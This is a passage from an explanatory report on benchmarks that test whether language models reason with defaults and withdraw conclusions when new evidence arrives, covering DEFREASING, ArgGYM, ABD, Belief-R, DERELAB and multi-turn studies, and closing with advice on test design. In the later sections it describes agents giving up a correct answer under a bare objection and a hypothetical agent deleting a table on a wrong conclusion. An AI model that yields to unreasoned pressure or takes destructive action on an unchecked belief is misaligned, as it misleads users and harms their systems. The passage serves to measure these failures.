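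Deveci and colleagues ran DEFREASING on Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and it scored 70.0 per cent. It scored at least 92.9 per cent on four of the five subsets but 5.4 per cent on the other, which holds 736 of the 2,392 questions. Guessing would score far higher than 5.4 per cent, so the model must have followed some consistent policy that conflicts with the answer key. The policy may be bad, or the key may rest on a disputable convention like those on which the formal standards differ. Anyone who uses DEFREASING should report the subsets separately and read the questions in the low-scoring subset before treating the score as a failure of reasoning.

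Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the other set against expert judgements. A typical prompt gives the premises that adults have driving licences and that Mary has none. The model must then answer yes or no to whether it can be defeasibly inferred that Mary is not an adult, and the expected answer is yes. The set has 20 patterns of inference with 20 items each, and further versions use invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean". The main scores use 15 test patterns whose answers experts do not dispute.

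The 28 models date from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 per cent, while seven models scored close to 50 per cent, the rate for random guessing. Random guessing is a lenient baseline because the right answer is yes for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a program that always answered yes would score about 80 per cent. Llama 2 Chat scored 79.9 per cent in its 13-billion-parameter version and 78.1 per cent in its 70-billion-parameter version, which may reflect little more than a tendency to answer yes.

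A second experiment supports that suspicion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked models whether "Chuck is cute" deductively follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It doesn't, because the generic allows exceptions. On this simplest pattern, the models were right 80.5 per cent of the time when asked about defeasible inference, but only 25.1 per cent of the time when asked about deduction. Models that did better on the defeasible question tended to do worse on the deductive one. They may have been reading "cats" as "all cats", or just saying yes. A high score for accepting default conclusions therefore means little unless the test also has enough items where the model should reject the conclusion.

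The models did much worse on some patterns than on others. They were right 87.0 per cent of the time when the premises directly contradicted the default conclusion, as when birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety does not fly. They did worse when the exception concerned something else. For example, if heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table, the textbook conclusion is that B is on the table. Here the models averaged 59.2 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored far below chance. Elio and Pelletier's students also departed from the textbook answer on such problems. On the Nixon diamond, the Claude models scored above 80 per cent, but one version of GPT-4 Turbo scored below chance.

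Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their scores. Models that scored above 75 per cent without it dropped by 11 percentage points on average, but the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. In the wrong answers that Kirkpatrick and Sterken read, models had treated exceptions as counterexamples, insisted on deductive proof, or relied on statistics.

Wording also affected which models did well. On the blocks pattern, replacing "infer" with a near-synonym made little difference, but some other rewordings made a large difference, and model scores under one of them did not correlate with scores under the original wording. An evaluator should therefore try several phrasings before comparing two models on a set like this.

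### Writing the exception

In all these sets, the author supplies the exceptions, but an agent often has to work them out itself. If three backups fail on the same night, the agent could conclude that backups fail when the disk is full, or just list the three databases as exceptions. Both account for the failures, but only the first will help it predict the next one.

Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested models on an abstract version of this problem. Each item describes several small "worlds", with around ten objects in each, and lists which objects have the properties P and Q and which pairs stand in the relations R and S. The letters have no everyday meaning. A default rule comes with them, for example

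$$\forall x\,\big(\exists y\,(R(x,y)\wedge P(y))\wedge\neg\mathrm{Ab}(x)\rightarrow Q(x)\big),$$

which means that anything related by R to something with property P has property Q, unless it is abnormal. Some objects break the rule. The model has to write one definition of "abnormal" that covers the rule-breakers in every world and marks as few objects as possible. If every rule-breaker happens to stand in relation S to something, for instance, "stands in relation S to something" would do.

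A solver called Z3 checks the definition in each world and counts the exceptions. The count matters because a definition that makes everything abnormal always passes. Batzoglou then tested each definition on five fresh worlds from the same generator. The table gives results from early 2026 for five of the eleven models, over 600 items.

| Model | Valid in the worlds shown | Valid in the fresh worlds | Average length of valid definitions (symbols) |
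|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |

A definition fails if it breaks in even one of the five fresh worlds, so the middle column is a strict measure. But the fresh worlds were not harder, since Batzoglou had chosen only the original worlds to defeat simple shortcuts.

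GPT-5.4's definitions marked the fewest unnecessary objects in the worlds shown, but they were long formulas that often just listed special cases. Across models, 85 per cent of valid definitions no longer than the generator's own also worked in the fresh worlds, compared with 28 per cent of longer ones. Results were worse when information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 100 to 87 per cent when it had all the facts, but from 99 to 49 per cent when a definition had to work however the unknown facts turned out.

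### ArgGYM

Deveci and colleagues released ArgGYM in September 2026. It is the most detailed of these tests, because it divides default reasoning into twelve tasks that use the same formal system, ASPIC+. Each task has 120 items, for a total of 1,440, spread over fifteen levels of increasingly rich structure. Half the items use the last-link principle and half use the weakest-link principle, and each half is split equally between the elitist and democratic orderings.

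Most items list premises and rules in code. For example, the rule "ko9 => ls2" means that ko9 is a defeasible reason for ls2. Another rule might support the opposite of ls2. In one task, the model marks each of several claims as justified, overruled or undecided.

One item is more demanding because the model has to diagnose defeat. It is told that a claim is not justified and has to find every point where the claim's support fails. The support fails at three points: a stronger opposing premise undermines one premise, another argument undercuts a rule, and a third rebuts an intermediate conclusion. For two of these defeaters, the model also has to name the rule that protects each from a counterattack. An agent would need the same skill to explain that the cached page undercuts the green light and that the engineer's correction has not reinstated it.

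A program called PyArg computes the verdicts. For the six tasks in which the model changes a set of rules, PyArg makes the change and checks whether it has the required effect. Any working solution counts if it is at most twice as long as the shortest one on record. Deveci and colleagues also ran a separately written program on 11,400 sets of rules, and it agreed with PyArg on the status of every claim. Errors in the answer key are therefore unlikely, though the answers are correct only relative to ASPIC+ with the stated settings.

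They tested 18 models, many of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved nothing. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 29.0 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.9 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 82.4 per cent with high effort. There are no scores for Claude models or for OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

The table shows the percentage of items that each of two models solved completely. Gemini ran at medium effort, at which it scored 77.8 per cent overall, and DeepSeek ran at high effort.

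| Task | What the model has to do | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Turn a description in words into formal rules | 98.3 | 67.5 |
| Support chain | List the premises and rules behind a conclusion, in order | 88.3 | 60.0 |
| Defeat diagnosis | Find every point where support for a claim fails, and why | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| Claim status | Mark claims as justified, overruled or undecided | 63.3 | 34.2 |
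| Other semantics | Judge claims under a stated way of selecting arguments, such as preferred sets | 92.5 | 15.8 |
| Update | Find which claims change status after a change to the theory | 84.2 | 46.7 |
| Preferences | Add priorities that give claims the requested statuses | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Counter-argument | Make the opposite of an accepted claim justified | 76.7 | 34.2 |
| Counter-argument, strict rules allowed | Do the same, with exceptionless rules also available | 31.7 | 13.3 |
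| Attack | Get an accepted claim overruled | 98.3 | 32.5 |
| Defence | Get an attacked claim justified | 90.8 | 54.2 |
| Attack and defence | Get one claim overruled and another justified | 94.2 | 70.8 |

The update task is the closest match for testing retraction, because the model has to work out how far the effects of a change spread. It also separates models well. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 5.0 per cent of the items and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 86.7 per cent. At low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 53.3 per cent.

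On defeat diagnosis, by contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57.5 per cent at low, medium and high effort alike, which suggests that more reasoning of the same kind doesn't fix whatever goes wrong. Its answers were nearly right, with an average partial score of 93.6 out of 100 at high effort. This gap between partly and completely correct answers appears throughout ArgGYM. In reasoning mode, where a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, Qwen3.5-27B had a partial score of 88.7 on claim status but got only 35.8 per cent of items completely right. At the five highest levels, its partial score was still 84.5, but the share of completely correct answers fell to 10.0 per cent.

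Some gap is inevitable, because a model that gets five out of six claims right earns most of the partial credit but fails the item. Formatting explains almost none of the gap, since only six of the 11,671 failed answers that Deveci and colleagues examined were correct answers in the wrong layout. Errors were concentrated in particular items, so they don't look like small random slips, which would spread evenly. On the claim status task, errors were associated with long chains of reasoning and with claims whose correct status was "undecided". GPT-4o also had trouble with undecided claims in the Arkon test.

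Which score to use depends on how the agent will use its conclusions. If it acts on one conclusion at a time, the share of claims it gets right is more informative. If it will carry out a ten-step plan that relies on all of them, the share of answers with every claim right matters more, because a single wrong status can lead the agent to delete the table.

The choice of link principle greatly affects scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9 per cent of last-link items and 71.8 per cent of weakest-link items. The two halves contain different items, which could explain part of this difference. Deveci and colleagues therefore gave Qwen3.5-4B the same 60 weakest-link claim status problems with the principle changed to last-link, and its score rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. Switching last-link problems to weakest-link made no clear difference. An evaluator who thinks a factual chain is only as strong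 as its weakest step should look at the weakest-link scores, since the overall score may be too favourable.

Scores on the two counter-argument tasks also need to be compared with care. The tasks use the same problems, but one also allows strict rules, which have no exceptions. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.7 per cent without strict rules and 60.0 per cent with them, even though an extra option should make a problem easier. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, which lowers the maximum length of an acceptable answer, so some of the failures may be solutions that work but are too long.

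### Which older sets still separate models

Deveci and colleagues also ran the older sets, so the sets can be compared on the same model. All scores below are for Qwen3.5-4B in reasoning mode.

| Test | Questions | Source of the verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNMR | 10,000 | Stated default rules | 94.1% |
| BoardgameQA | 15,000 | Generator and solver | 92.8% |
| LogicBench | 2,020 | Logical pattern of the item | 84.4% |
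| δ-NLI | 15,414 | Human judgement | 82.4% |
| DEFREASING | 2,392 | Inheritance rules | 70.0% |
| ArgGYM | 1,440 | Argumentation program | 20.8% |

BoardgameQA was hard in 2023, but a model this small now gets nearly everything right, scoring 88.9 per cent even on three-step puzzles. LogicNMR is now similarly easy. Neither benchmark can show much improvement from a larger model, although a low score on either would still be a useful warning.

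LogicBench barely distinguishes between models. Twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting all scored between 81.7 and 85.5 per cent on it, although their ArgGYM scores ranged from 1.3 to 39.3 per cent. The LogicBench scores may cluster because some of the questions the models miss are ambiguous or have disputable answers. The total score is also a poor measure of default reasoning, which accounts for only 600 of the 2,020 questions. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 76 per cent on those questions, compared with 96.9 per cent on multiple-choice questions in propositional logic, the simplest kind of deductive logic. Anyone who still uses LogicBench would get a better measure of default reasoning by scoring the 600 questions separately.

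δ-NLI holds up better. Over the same twelve combinations, its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.82 with ArgGYM's, where 1 would mean an identical order. For LogicNMR the figure was 0.70, and for DEFREASING it was −0.38, so models that did better on ArgGYM tended to do slightly worse there. With only twelve combinations, these figures are rough. Agreement with ArgGYM also doesn't prove that a test is good, since both may partly measure general ability. But it is some evidence that δ-NLI's everyday sentences still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

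### Familiar or invented content

A question about whether penguins fly is a poor test of default reasoning, because a model can answer from memory and ignore the rules in the prompt. Using invented words such as "Zarpies" and "Arkons" prevents this. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study, the invented words made little difference to the pattern of answers, with an average correlation of 0.95 between the ordinary and invented versions. This is reassuring about the study's ordinary items, but it covers only one set of short questions. An evaluator can run the same check on a new set with little effort.

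Invented words also prevent a benchmark from testing background knowledge, which an agent needs to recognise some defeaters. For example, a model has to know what caching is to see that a cached page undercuts a green light, because no rule in the log will explain it. BoardgameQA tests a little of this knowledge. In some of its puzzles, the dog is in Montreal and a rule applies to dogs in Canada, so the model must know that Montreal is in Canada. A benchmark written entirely in invented words can show that a model applies stated rules correctly, but not that it would recognise a defeater that nobody has labelled.

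### Formal or everyday language

ArgGYM and ABD can score answers exactly because their items leave nothing to interpretation. When items are in everyday language, people can again dispute which conclusion is correct, and δ-NLI settles these disputes only by the judgments of its human annotators. A wrong answer in ArgGYM is therefore good evidence of a reasoning error, provided the prompt states the settings, but one in δ-NLI may be a reasonable difference of opinion.

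A right answer in a formal test carries over less well to an agent's work. ArgGYM's formalisation task partly bridges this gap, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 99.2 per cent of it at high effort. But the task's descriptions come from templates written to express premises, rules and priorities. An engineer's message that "the dashboard's been weird since Monday" doesn't label any of these, and deciding what it attacks is a large part of the work. A sensible choice is to check the reasoning with ArgGYM's update and diagnosis tasks, then write a few dozen items from the agent's own logs and messages, stating the correct verdict and its assumptions for each.

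### Fixed or generated items

A fixed set of questions lets people compare models tested months apart, but the questions and answers can end up in training data. A high score on a set published in 2020 may therefore partly reflect memorization. A generator can supply questions that no model has seen. ArgGYM includes both 1,440 fixed items and a program that makes new ones.

New test items can still be familiar to a model, because they share the structure of other problems from the same generator. When Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on generated problems, its score on unseen ArgGYM items rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent, while its DEFREASING score barely changed. Evaluators should ask whether a model's developer trained it on problems from the same generator, and include at least one test from a different source.

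A benchmark on which the model answers only once can't test whether it retracts a conclusion, even if the items are fresh and the verdicts exact. Belief-R and DERELAB present evidence in stages, so the model has an earlier conclusion to withdraw. On the Belief-R items where new evidence called for a change, Qwen3.5-4B revised its conclusion correctly only 2.4 per cent of the time, though it scored 92.8 per cent on BoardgameQA.

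## Testing whether a model withdraws an answer it has given

When a defeater arrives after a model has answered, the model faces two difficulties that it doesn't face when everything is in a single prompt. Its earlier answer is now part of its input and can influence its next reply along with the evidence. It also has to connect the new information to a question it has already answered.

To isolate these difficulties, an evaluator needs conversations in which the model commits to an answer before it sees the defeater, and a comparison in which it gets the same evidence all at once.

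### Belief-R

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early test of this kind modelled on Byrne's library experiment. An item in this style starts with two premises implying that a woman with an essay to finish will study late in the library. The model chooses between "she will", "she will not" and "she may or may not", then receives a third premise. In 1,074 "update" questions, the third premise suggests a further requirement, such as the library staying open, so the expected answer becomes "may or may not". In 670 "maintain" questions, it only adds another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, so the first answer should stand. GPT-4 wrote the premises, and human annotators decided what each third premise implied. Wilie and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, roughly 65 per cent of the total.

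The overall score is the average of a model's accuracy on the update questions and its accuracy on the maintain questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 51.7, with 16.8 per cent on update questions and 86.7 per cent on maintain questions. Llama 3 70B followed at 51.5, with 11.0 and 92.1 per cent. Both scores are barely above the 50 that a model would get if it never changed a correct first answer. Mixtral 8x22B did best on the update questions, at 35.4 per cent, but got only 36.6 per cent of the maintain questions right. Asking models to reason step by step hardly helped on average.

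These scores are weak evidence about retraction, partly because Belief-R presents all three premises in a new query that omits the model's first answer. It therefore compares two separate single-prompt tests. The questions are also about what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises, and in deductive logic the first two premises guarantee that she will study late, whatever premise is added. A model that followed deductive logic would get every update question wrong and every maintain question right, which is close to what the best models did.

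Deveci and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-4B scored 2.4 per cent on the update questions, which fits this reading. This 2026 model applies stated rules well, but it did worse on those questions than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. It is a small model, though, so its score is weak evidence of how the largest models of 2026 would do.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) avoids the dispute over wording. It takes existing logic problems, makes one small edit to the evidence, and checks whether the model changes exactly the answers that the edit affects. The correct answer follows from the logic, but the test covers only one step of revision.

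### How DERELAB works

DERELAB, which Sadhu and colleagues released in August 2026, tests a model within a single conversation. The model first receives general rules and facts about invented objects, along with a question about whether a hypothesis holds. Updates then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model must answer only "yes", "no" or "unknown". In a much simplified example, the model is told that the Zibber is red and that red objects are generally cubic. Asked whether the Zibber is cubic, it should answer "yes", then change its answer to "no" if an update states that the Zibber isn't cubic.

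The 900 conversations contain 18,390 questions and divide equally between three structures, each with an easy and a hard version:

- **Default reasoning** uses a chain of rules, with up to 20 properties in the hard version. The updates include exceptions, irrelevant facts, and disputes between two experts, one of whom is more reliable.
- **Linear inheritance** passes properties down a single line of categories.
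- **Tree inheritance** adds branches, so news about a neighbouring branch should leave the answer alone.

A program computes the verdict after every update, using a theory of inheritance that Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky published in 1990. Information about a more specific category overrides information about a more general one, and the verdict is "unknown" if a tie is unresolved, as in the cautious reading of default logic.

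Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models with real names in place of the invented ones, and accuracy on the default reasoning answers changed by less than five percentage points. On tree inheritance, all seven models did better with real names, and Gemma-4-12B improved by 24 points. Unfamiliar names may therefore make tree inheritance harder for reasons unrelated to retraction.

### The bias gap

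The main measure in DERELAB compares updates that support what the model has just said with updates that defeat it:

$$\text{bias gap}=\text{accuracy on confirming updates}-\text{accuracy on defeating updates}$$

Both terms cover only turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", whether or not that answer was right. A model that handles both kinds of update equally well has a gap of 0. A model that always repeats "yes" gets nearly all the confirming updates right and all the defeating ones wrong, so its gap is close to 1.

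GPT-5.1 comes close to that extreme on default reasoning. It answered correctly after 97.0 per cent of confirming updates and 3.5 per cent of defeating ones, a gap of 0.935. The gap is hard to see from its overall accuracy on the same conversations (64.3 per cent on the easy set and 55.1 per cent on the hard one), because repeating the previous answer is often correct.

The table shows all ten set-ups that Sadhu and colleagues tested. They used nine models and ran Qwen3-32B both with and without reasoning mode. The first four columns of figures are for default reasoning. "Labelled as weakening" is the share of defeating updates that the model correctly described as weakening the hypothesis when asked separately after it had answered.

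| Model | Right after confirming updates (%) | Right after defeating updates (%) | Bias gap | Labelled as weakening (%) | Right after defeating updates, inheritance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 0.67 | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 0.55 | 85.1 | 53.5 |
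| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 0.22 | 66.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 0.09 | 97.0 | 68.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 0.08 | 88.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.01 | 70.8 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.01 | 73.2 | 66.4 |

Sadhu and colleagues also give an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer after a confirming update by the odds after a defeating one. For GPT-5.1 this is

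$$\frac{0.970/0.030}{0.035/0.965}\approx 891.$$

The odds ratio is misleading for comparing models, because odds grow very fast as accuracy nears 100 per cent. Gemma-4-31B got 90.7 per cent of defeating updates right, yet its odds ratio is 18.1, compared with 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 54.9 per cent right. Accuracy on defeating updates is a better first measure when choosing a model for an agent. The accuracy gap between confirming and defeating updates can also mislead, since a model can shrink it by doing worse on confirming updates.

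With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's gap on default reasoning fell from 0.67 to about 0.01, mostly because its accuracy on defeating updates rose from 30.7 to 87.3 per cent. Its accuracy on confirming updates fell by about ten points. The models without a reasoning mode had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which is not how people usually run agents. GPT-5.1's 3.5 per cent comes from that setting and might be very different if the model could reason before answering.

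### Whether the wrong answers were "yes" or "unknown"

An agent that still says "yes" after the log shows a failed backup will delete the table. An agent that says "unknown" has retracted the conclusion that the backup succeeded, even if the answer key requires "no". DERELAB counts both answers as errors. Sadhu and colleagues describe the models as continuing to answer "yes", but none of their tables separates wrong "yes" answers from wrong "unknown" answers, so the evidence that the models fail to retract is indirect.

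Judging by the number of turns in each category, GPT-5-mini seems to have given up "yes" about as readily as Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, which got most defeating updates right. Many of GPT-5-mini's errors were therefore probably "unknown". All the models received the same conversations, and a model that drops "yes" after a defeater will less often have "yes" as its current answer when later evidence supports the hypothesis. On default reasoning, GPT-5-mini's current answer was "yes" before 799 confirming updates and Qwen3-32B's in reasoning mode before 849, compared with 1,226 for Qwen3-32B without reasoning and 1,270 for GPT-5.1.

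Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model ended on its original, now wrong, answer when the correct answer had changed between the first and last question about a hypothesis. Qwen3-32B without reasoning did so 48 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini 2 per cent. These figures aren't conclusive, because the original answer may have been "unknown" rather than "yes". Taken with the turn counts, though, they suggest that GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B often kept "yes" and that GPT-5-mini mostly did not.

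The instructions may explain why GPT-5-mini would choose "unknown". The inheritance prompt includes an instruction to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks a property, and GPT-5-mini got 99.7 per cent of defeating updates right on that task. The default reasoning prompt has no instruction on when to choose "no" over "unknown", and the model got 20.3 per cent right. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of updates in default reasoning, which may also contribute.

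Some of the updates make "unknown" a sensible answer. About half the negative updates are flat denials, but the others only identify an object as an exception to a rule. Such an update can work as an undercutting defeater, like the message about the cached page. Sadhu and colleagues describe the expected change as "yes" to "no", so a model that answered "unknown" after learning of an exception could lose marks for a defensible answer.

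### Recognising a defeater without changing the answer

GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4 per cent of defeating updates as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer after only 20.3 per cent of them. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to apply updates whose effect the model can identify. However, if its wrong answers were mostly "unknown", they were consistent with its labels, because evidence that weakens a conclusion can be expected to change an answer from "yes" to "unknown".

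For some other models, the label is poor evidence that the model recognised a defeater. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 85.1 per cent of defeating updates as weakening, but it gave the same label to 83.9 per cent of negative statements that came after the hypothesis had already failed and so changed nothing. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the figures were 80.3 and 78.6 per cent. Both models seem to have reacted to negative wording. GPT-5-mini made this mistake only 7.1 per cent of the time, so it probably did recognise the defeaters.

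Question order also affects labelling accuracy. In the main experiment, models answered the question about the hypothesis before they labelled the update, so they could choose a label that suited the answer they had just given. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models. Accuracy in labelling defeating updates fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent for Gemma-4-31B, from 88.7 to 20.9 per cent for Gemma-4-12B, and from 80.3 to 41.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B. They did not reverse the order for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 or Llama-3.1-70B, so the most striking cases of apparent recognition have not been checked for this effect.

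Reversing the question order left the bias gap about the same for Gemma-4-31B and widened it for the other five models, for example from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B and from −0.01 to 0.26 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Labelling the update first did not help the models to use it. A near-zero gap under one question order therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will retract under another.

### Whether "confirmation bias" is the right name

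In people, confirmation bias covers how they search for, interpret and remember evidence. DERELAB supplies all the evidence and tests only whether the answer changes. Even in this narrower test, at least three behaviors would produce the same gap. A model might discount evidence against its answer, repeat its last answer regardless of the evidence, or tend to say "yes".

A fair test would also include turns where the model has answered "no" and then receives evidence for "yes". A model biased towards its own previous answers would tend to keep its "no", while one biased towards "yes" would switch readily. Sadhu and colleagues leave these turns out, calculating the gap only from turns where the previous answer was "yes". A bias towards "yes" is a real possibility, since many models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study appeared to have one. The measurements support the conclusion that several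 models are much worse at giving up "yes" than at keeping it, but finding the cause takes other experiments.

DERELAB tests the opposite failure, changing an answer when nothing relevant has happened. On the easy version of tree inheritance, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2 per cent of irrelevant updates, Llama-3.1-70B after 15.2 per cent, GPT-5.1 after 0.9 per cent and Gemma-4-31B after 0.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B was also right after only 25.5 per cent of defeating updates in the inheritance conversations, so it changed answers often but did not reliably respond to relevant updates. A low rate of wrong changes doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Gemma-4-E4B rarely changed its answer after irrelevant updates, but it was right less than half the time on those turns because it kept answers that were already wrong.

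Even models that ignore irrelevant updates do worse when more steps separate a relevant update from the hypothesis. In tree inheritance, each extra step reduced the probability that Gemma-4-31B gave to the correct answer by about six percentage points. An agent can face the same difficulty when an update about a storage disk affects a conclusion three inferences away.

### When requirements arrive in pieces

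DERELAB never shows a model all the updates in one prompt, so it can't separate the effect of an earlier answer from the difficulty of the reasoning. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) included a single-prompt condition in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took about 600 instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving word problems, and split each instruction into pieces. Fifteen models received the pieces from a simulated user over several turns, and also all together in one prompt.

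In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers at this point will probably give three hours, on the assumption that nothing else matters. The user then defeats that answer by adding that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay loses eight an hour, so he gains only twelve and needs five hours.

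With all the pieces in one prompt, models did 95.1 per cent as well as with the original instruction, so splitting the text lost little information. When the pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by 39 per cent on average, even though the scoring favoured the conversations by giving a model credit for the best of its several attempts. Most of the loss was in consistency. Scores in a model's best runs fell by about 16 per cent, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to around 50 points.

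On the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may differ from those on which they wait. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on. On several tasks, the final attempts were 20 to 300 per cent longer than solutions written from a complete prompt, which suggests that the models kept adding to a draft instead of removing assumptions that new information had overturned.

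The best evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from an experiment in which the user ended the usual piecemeal conversation by restating every requirement in one message. According to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), this recap also told the model that its previous solutions were wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.6 across four tasks with the recap, compared with 59.1 without it and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a fresh prompt. The recap and the fresh prompt both contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point difference between them suggests that the preceding conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, lowered its score. Warning models in advance that the requirements would arrive piecemeal raised scores by only about one point.

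OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in the study, deteriorated as much as the other models. This seems to conflict with Qwen3-32B's improvement in reasoning mode on DERELAB, but there the model has to withdraw a one-word answer, whereas in the piecemeal conversations it often has to withdraw a whole program or database query with several assumptions built in. The reasoning models' replies in those conversations were also about 33 per cent longer than the others'. An agent's earlier output looks more like a program or query than a single word, so good results on one-word answers may not hold for agents.

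Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Training can also reduce the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks given in pieces over several turns rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent after it learned to hold off answering in the middle turns and to answer at the end as it would if given the whole task in one prompt.

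Much of the performance loss in these studies may have causes other than failed retraction. A late message may add a requirement that contradicts nothing earlier, and a model can lose information from the middle of a conversation even if it kept no earlier assumption. The simulated users never changed their minds, so the studies don't cover withdrawn requirements.

### Running such a test

An evaluator can combine the strengths of these designs in a fairly small test:

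1. **Write matched conversations.** Start each with evidence that supports a conclusion, then prepare versions with a confirming update, a rebutting defeater, an undercutting defeater and an irrelevant fact. Add a version in which a correction reinstates the conclusion. State the correct verdict after every turn, along with the assumptions behind it. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), a test for connected robots, similarly uses separate scenarios for justified revision, weak counterevidence, late-arriving evidence and unreliable sources.
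2. **Include the mirror image.** In half the conversations, make "no" the correct first answer and let the defeater support "yes" or remove the reason for "no". This distinguishes reluctance to retract from a habit of agreeing.
3. **Present the evidence in two ways.** In one, the model answers before the update arrives and its answer stays in the conversation. In the other, a fresh prompt contains all the evidence. Compare the two only on conversations where the model's first answer was correct, since a model that never drew the conclusion has nothing to retract.
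4. **Define the answers and count each one.** Tell the model that "no" means the evidence supports the opposite and "unknown" means it supports neither side. Then report how often the model kept its answer, moved to "unknown" or reversed it.
5. **Ask about the update separately.** To find out whether the model recognises a defeater, put that question in a copy of the conversation, so that neither answer can influence the other. Include negative statements that change nothing.
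6. **Match the setting in which the agent will work.** Use the same reasoning mode, let the model write answers of realistic length, and finish some conversations with a choice of action, such as whether to delete the table. Run each conversation several times, because results can vary widely between runs.

A hundred different conversations with defeaters are enough to detect a large problem. If the model retracts correctly in 20 of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Objections that give no reason belong in a separate test, because a model that drops its answer under pressure would otherwise appear to retract correctly.

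## Telling a justified retraction from an unjustified one

A model that retracts its answer whenever anyone disputes it will pass any test made up only of defeaters. Suppose a test has 100 conversations with a defeater and 100 in which the user merely objects, for example by saying "I don't think that's right". The model should retract its answer in the first 100 and keep it in the second.

| Model | Retracts after a defeater | Retracts after a bare objection | Right overall | Difference between the rates |
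|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | (90 + 40) / 200 = 65% | 30 points |
| B | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | (60 + 95) / 200 = 77.5% | 55 points |
| Always gives way | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 0 points |

A scores 30 points higher than B on the defeaters alone, and the model that always retracts scores higher than both. B is ahead when the objections are included.

B's lead depends on the even split. If a share $p$ of the challenges are real defeaters, A's accuracy is $0.9p+0.4(1-p)$ and B's is $0.6p+0.95(1-p)$, so A overtakes B once $p$ exceeds about 0.65. The better choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the even split, A misses 10 defeaters and retracts needlessly 60 times, while B misses 40 and retracts needlessly 5 times. A is then the better choice if a missed defeater does more than 55/30, or about 1.8, times as much harm as a needless retraction.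 A missed defeater probably does that much harm when the agent deletes tables, although needless checks have drawbacks too. An evaluator should report both error rates so that readers can apply their own mix of challenges and their own estimates of harm.

### Control conditions

Bare objections are only one way to tempt a model into an unjustified retraction. Suppose the agent has concluded from the green light and the storage log that last night's backup succeeded. A test could then include these controls:

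| Control | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | A user with no access to the system doubts that the backup worked | Keep the conclusion; rereading the log is fine |
| Irrelevant fact | The billing server gets a new backup schedule next month | Keep the conclusion |
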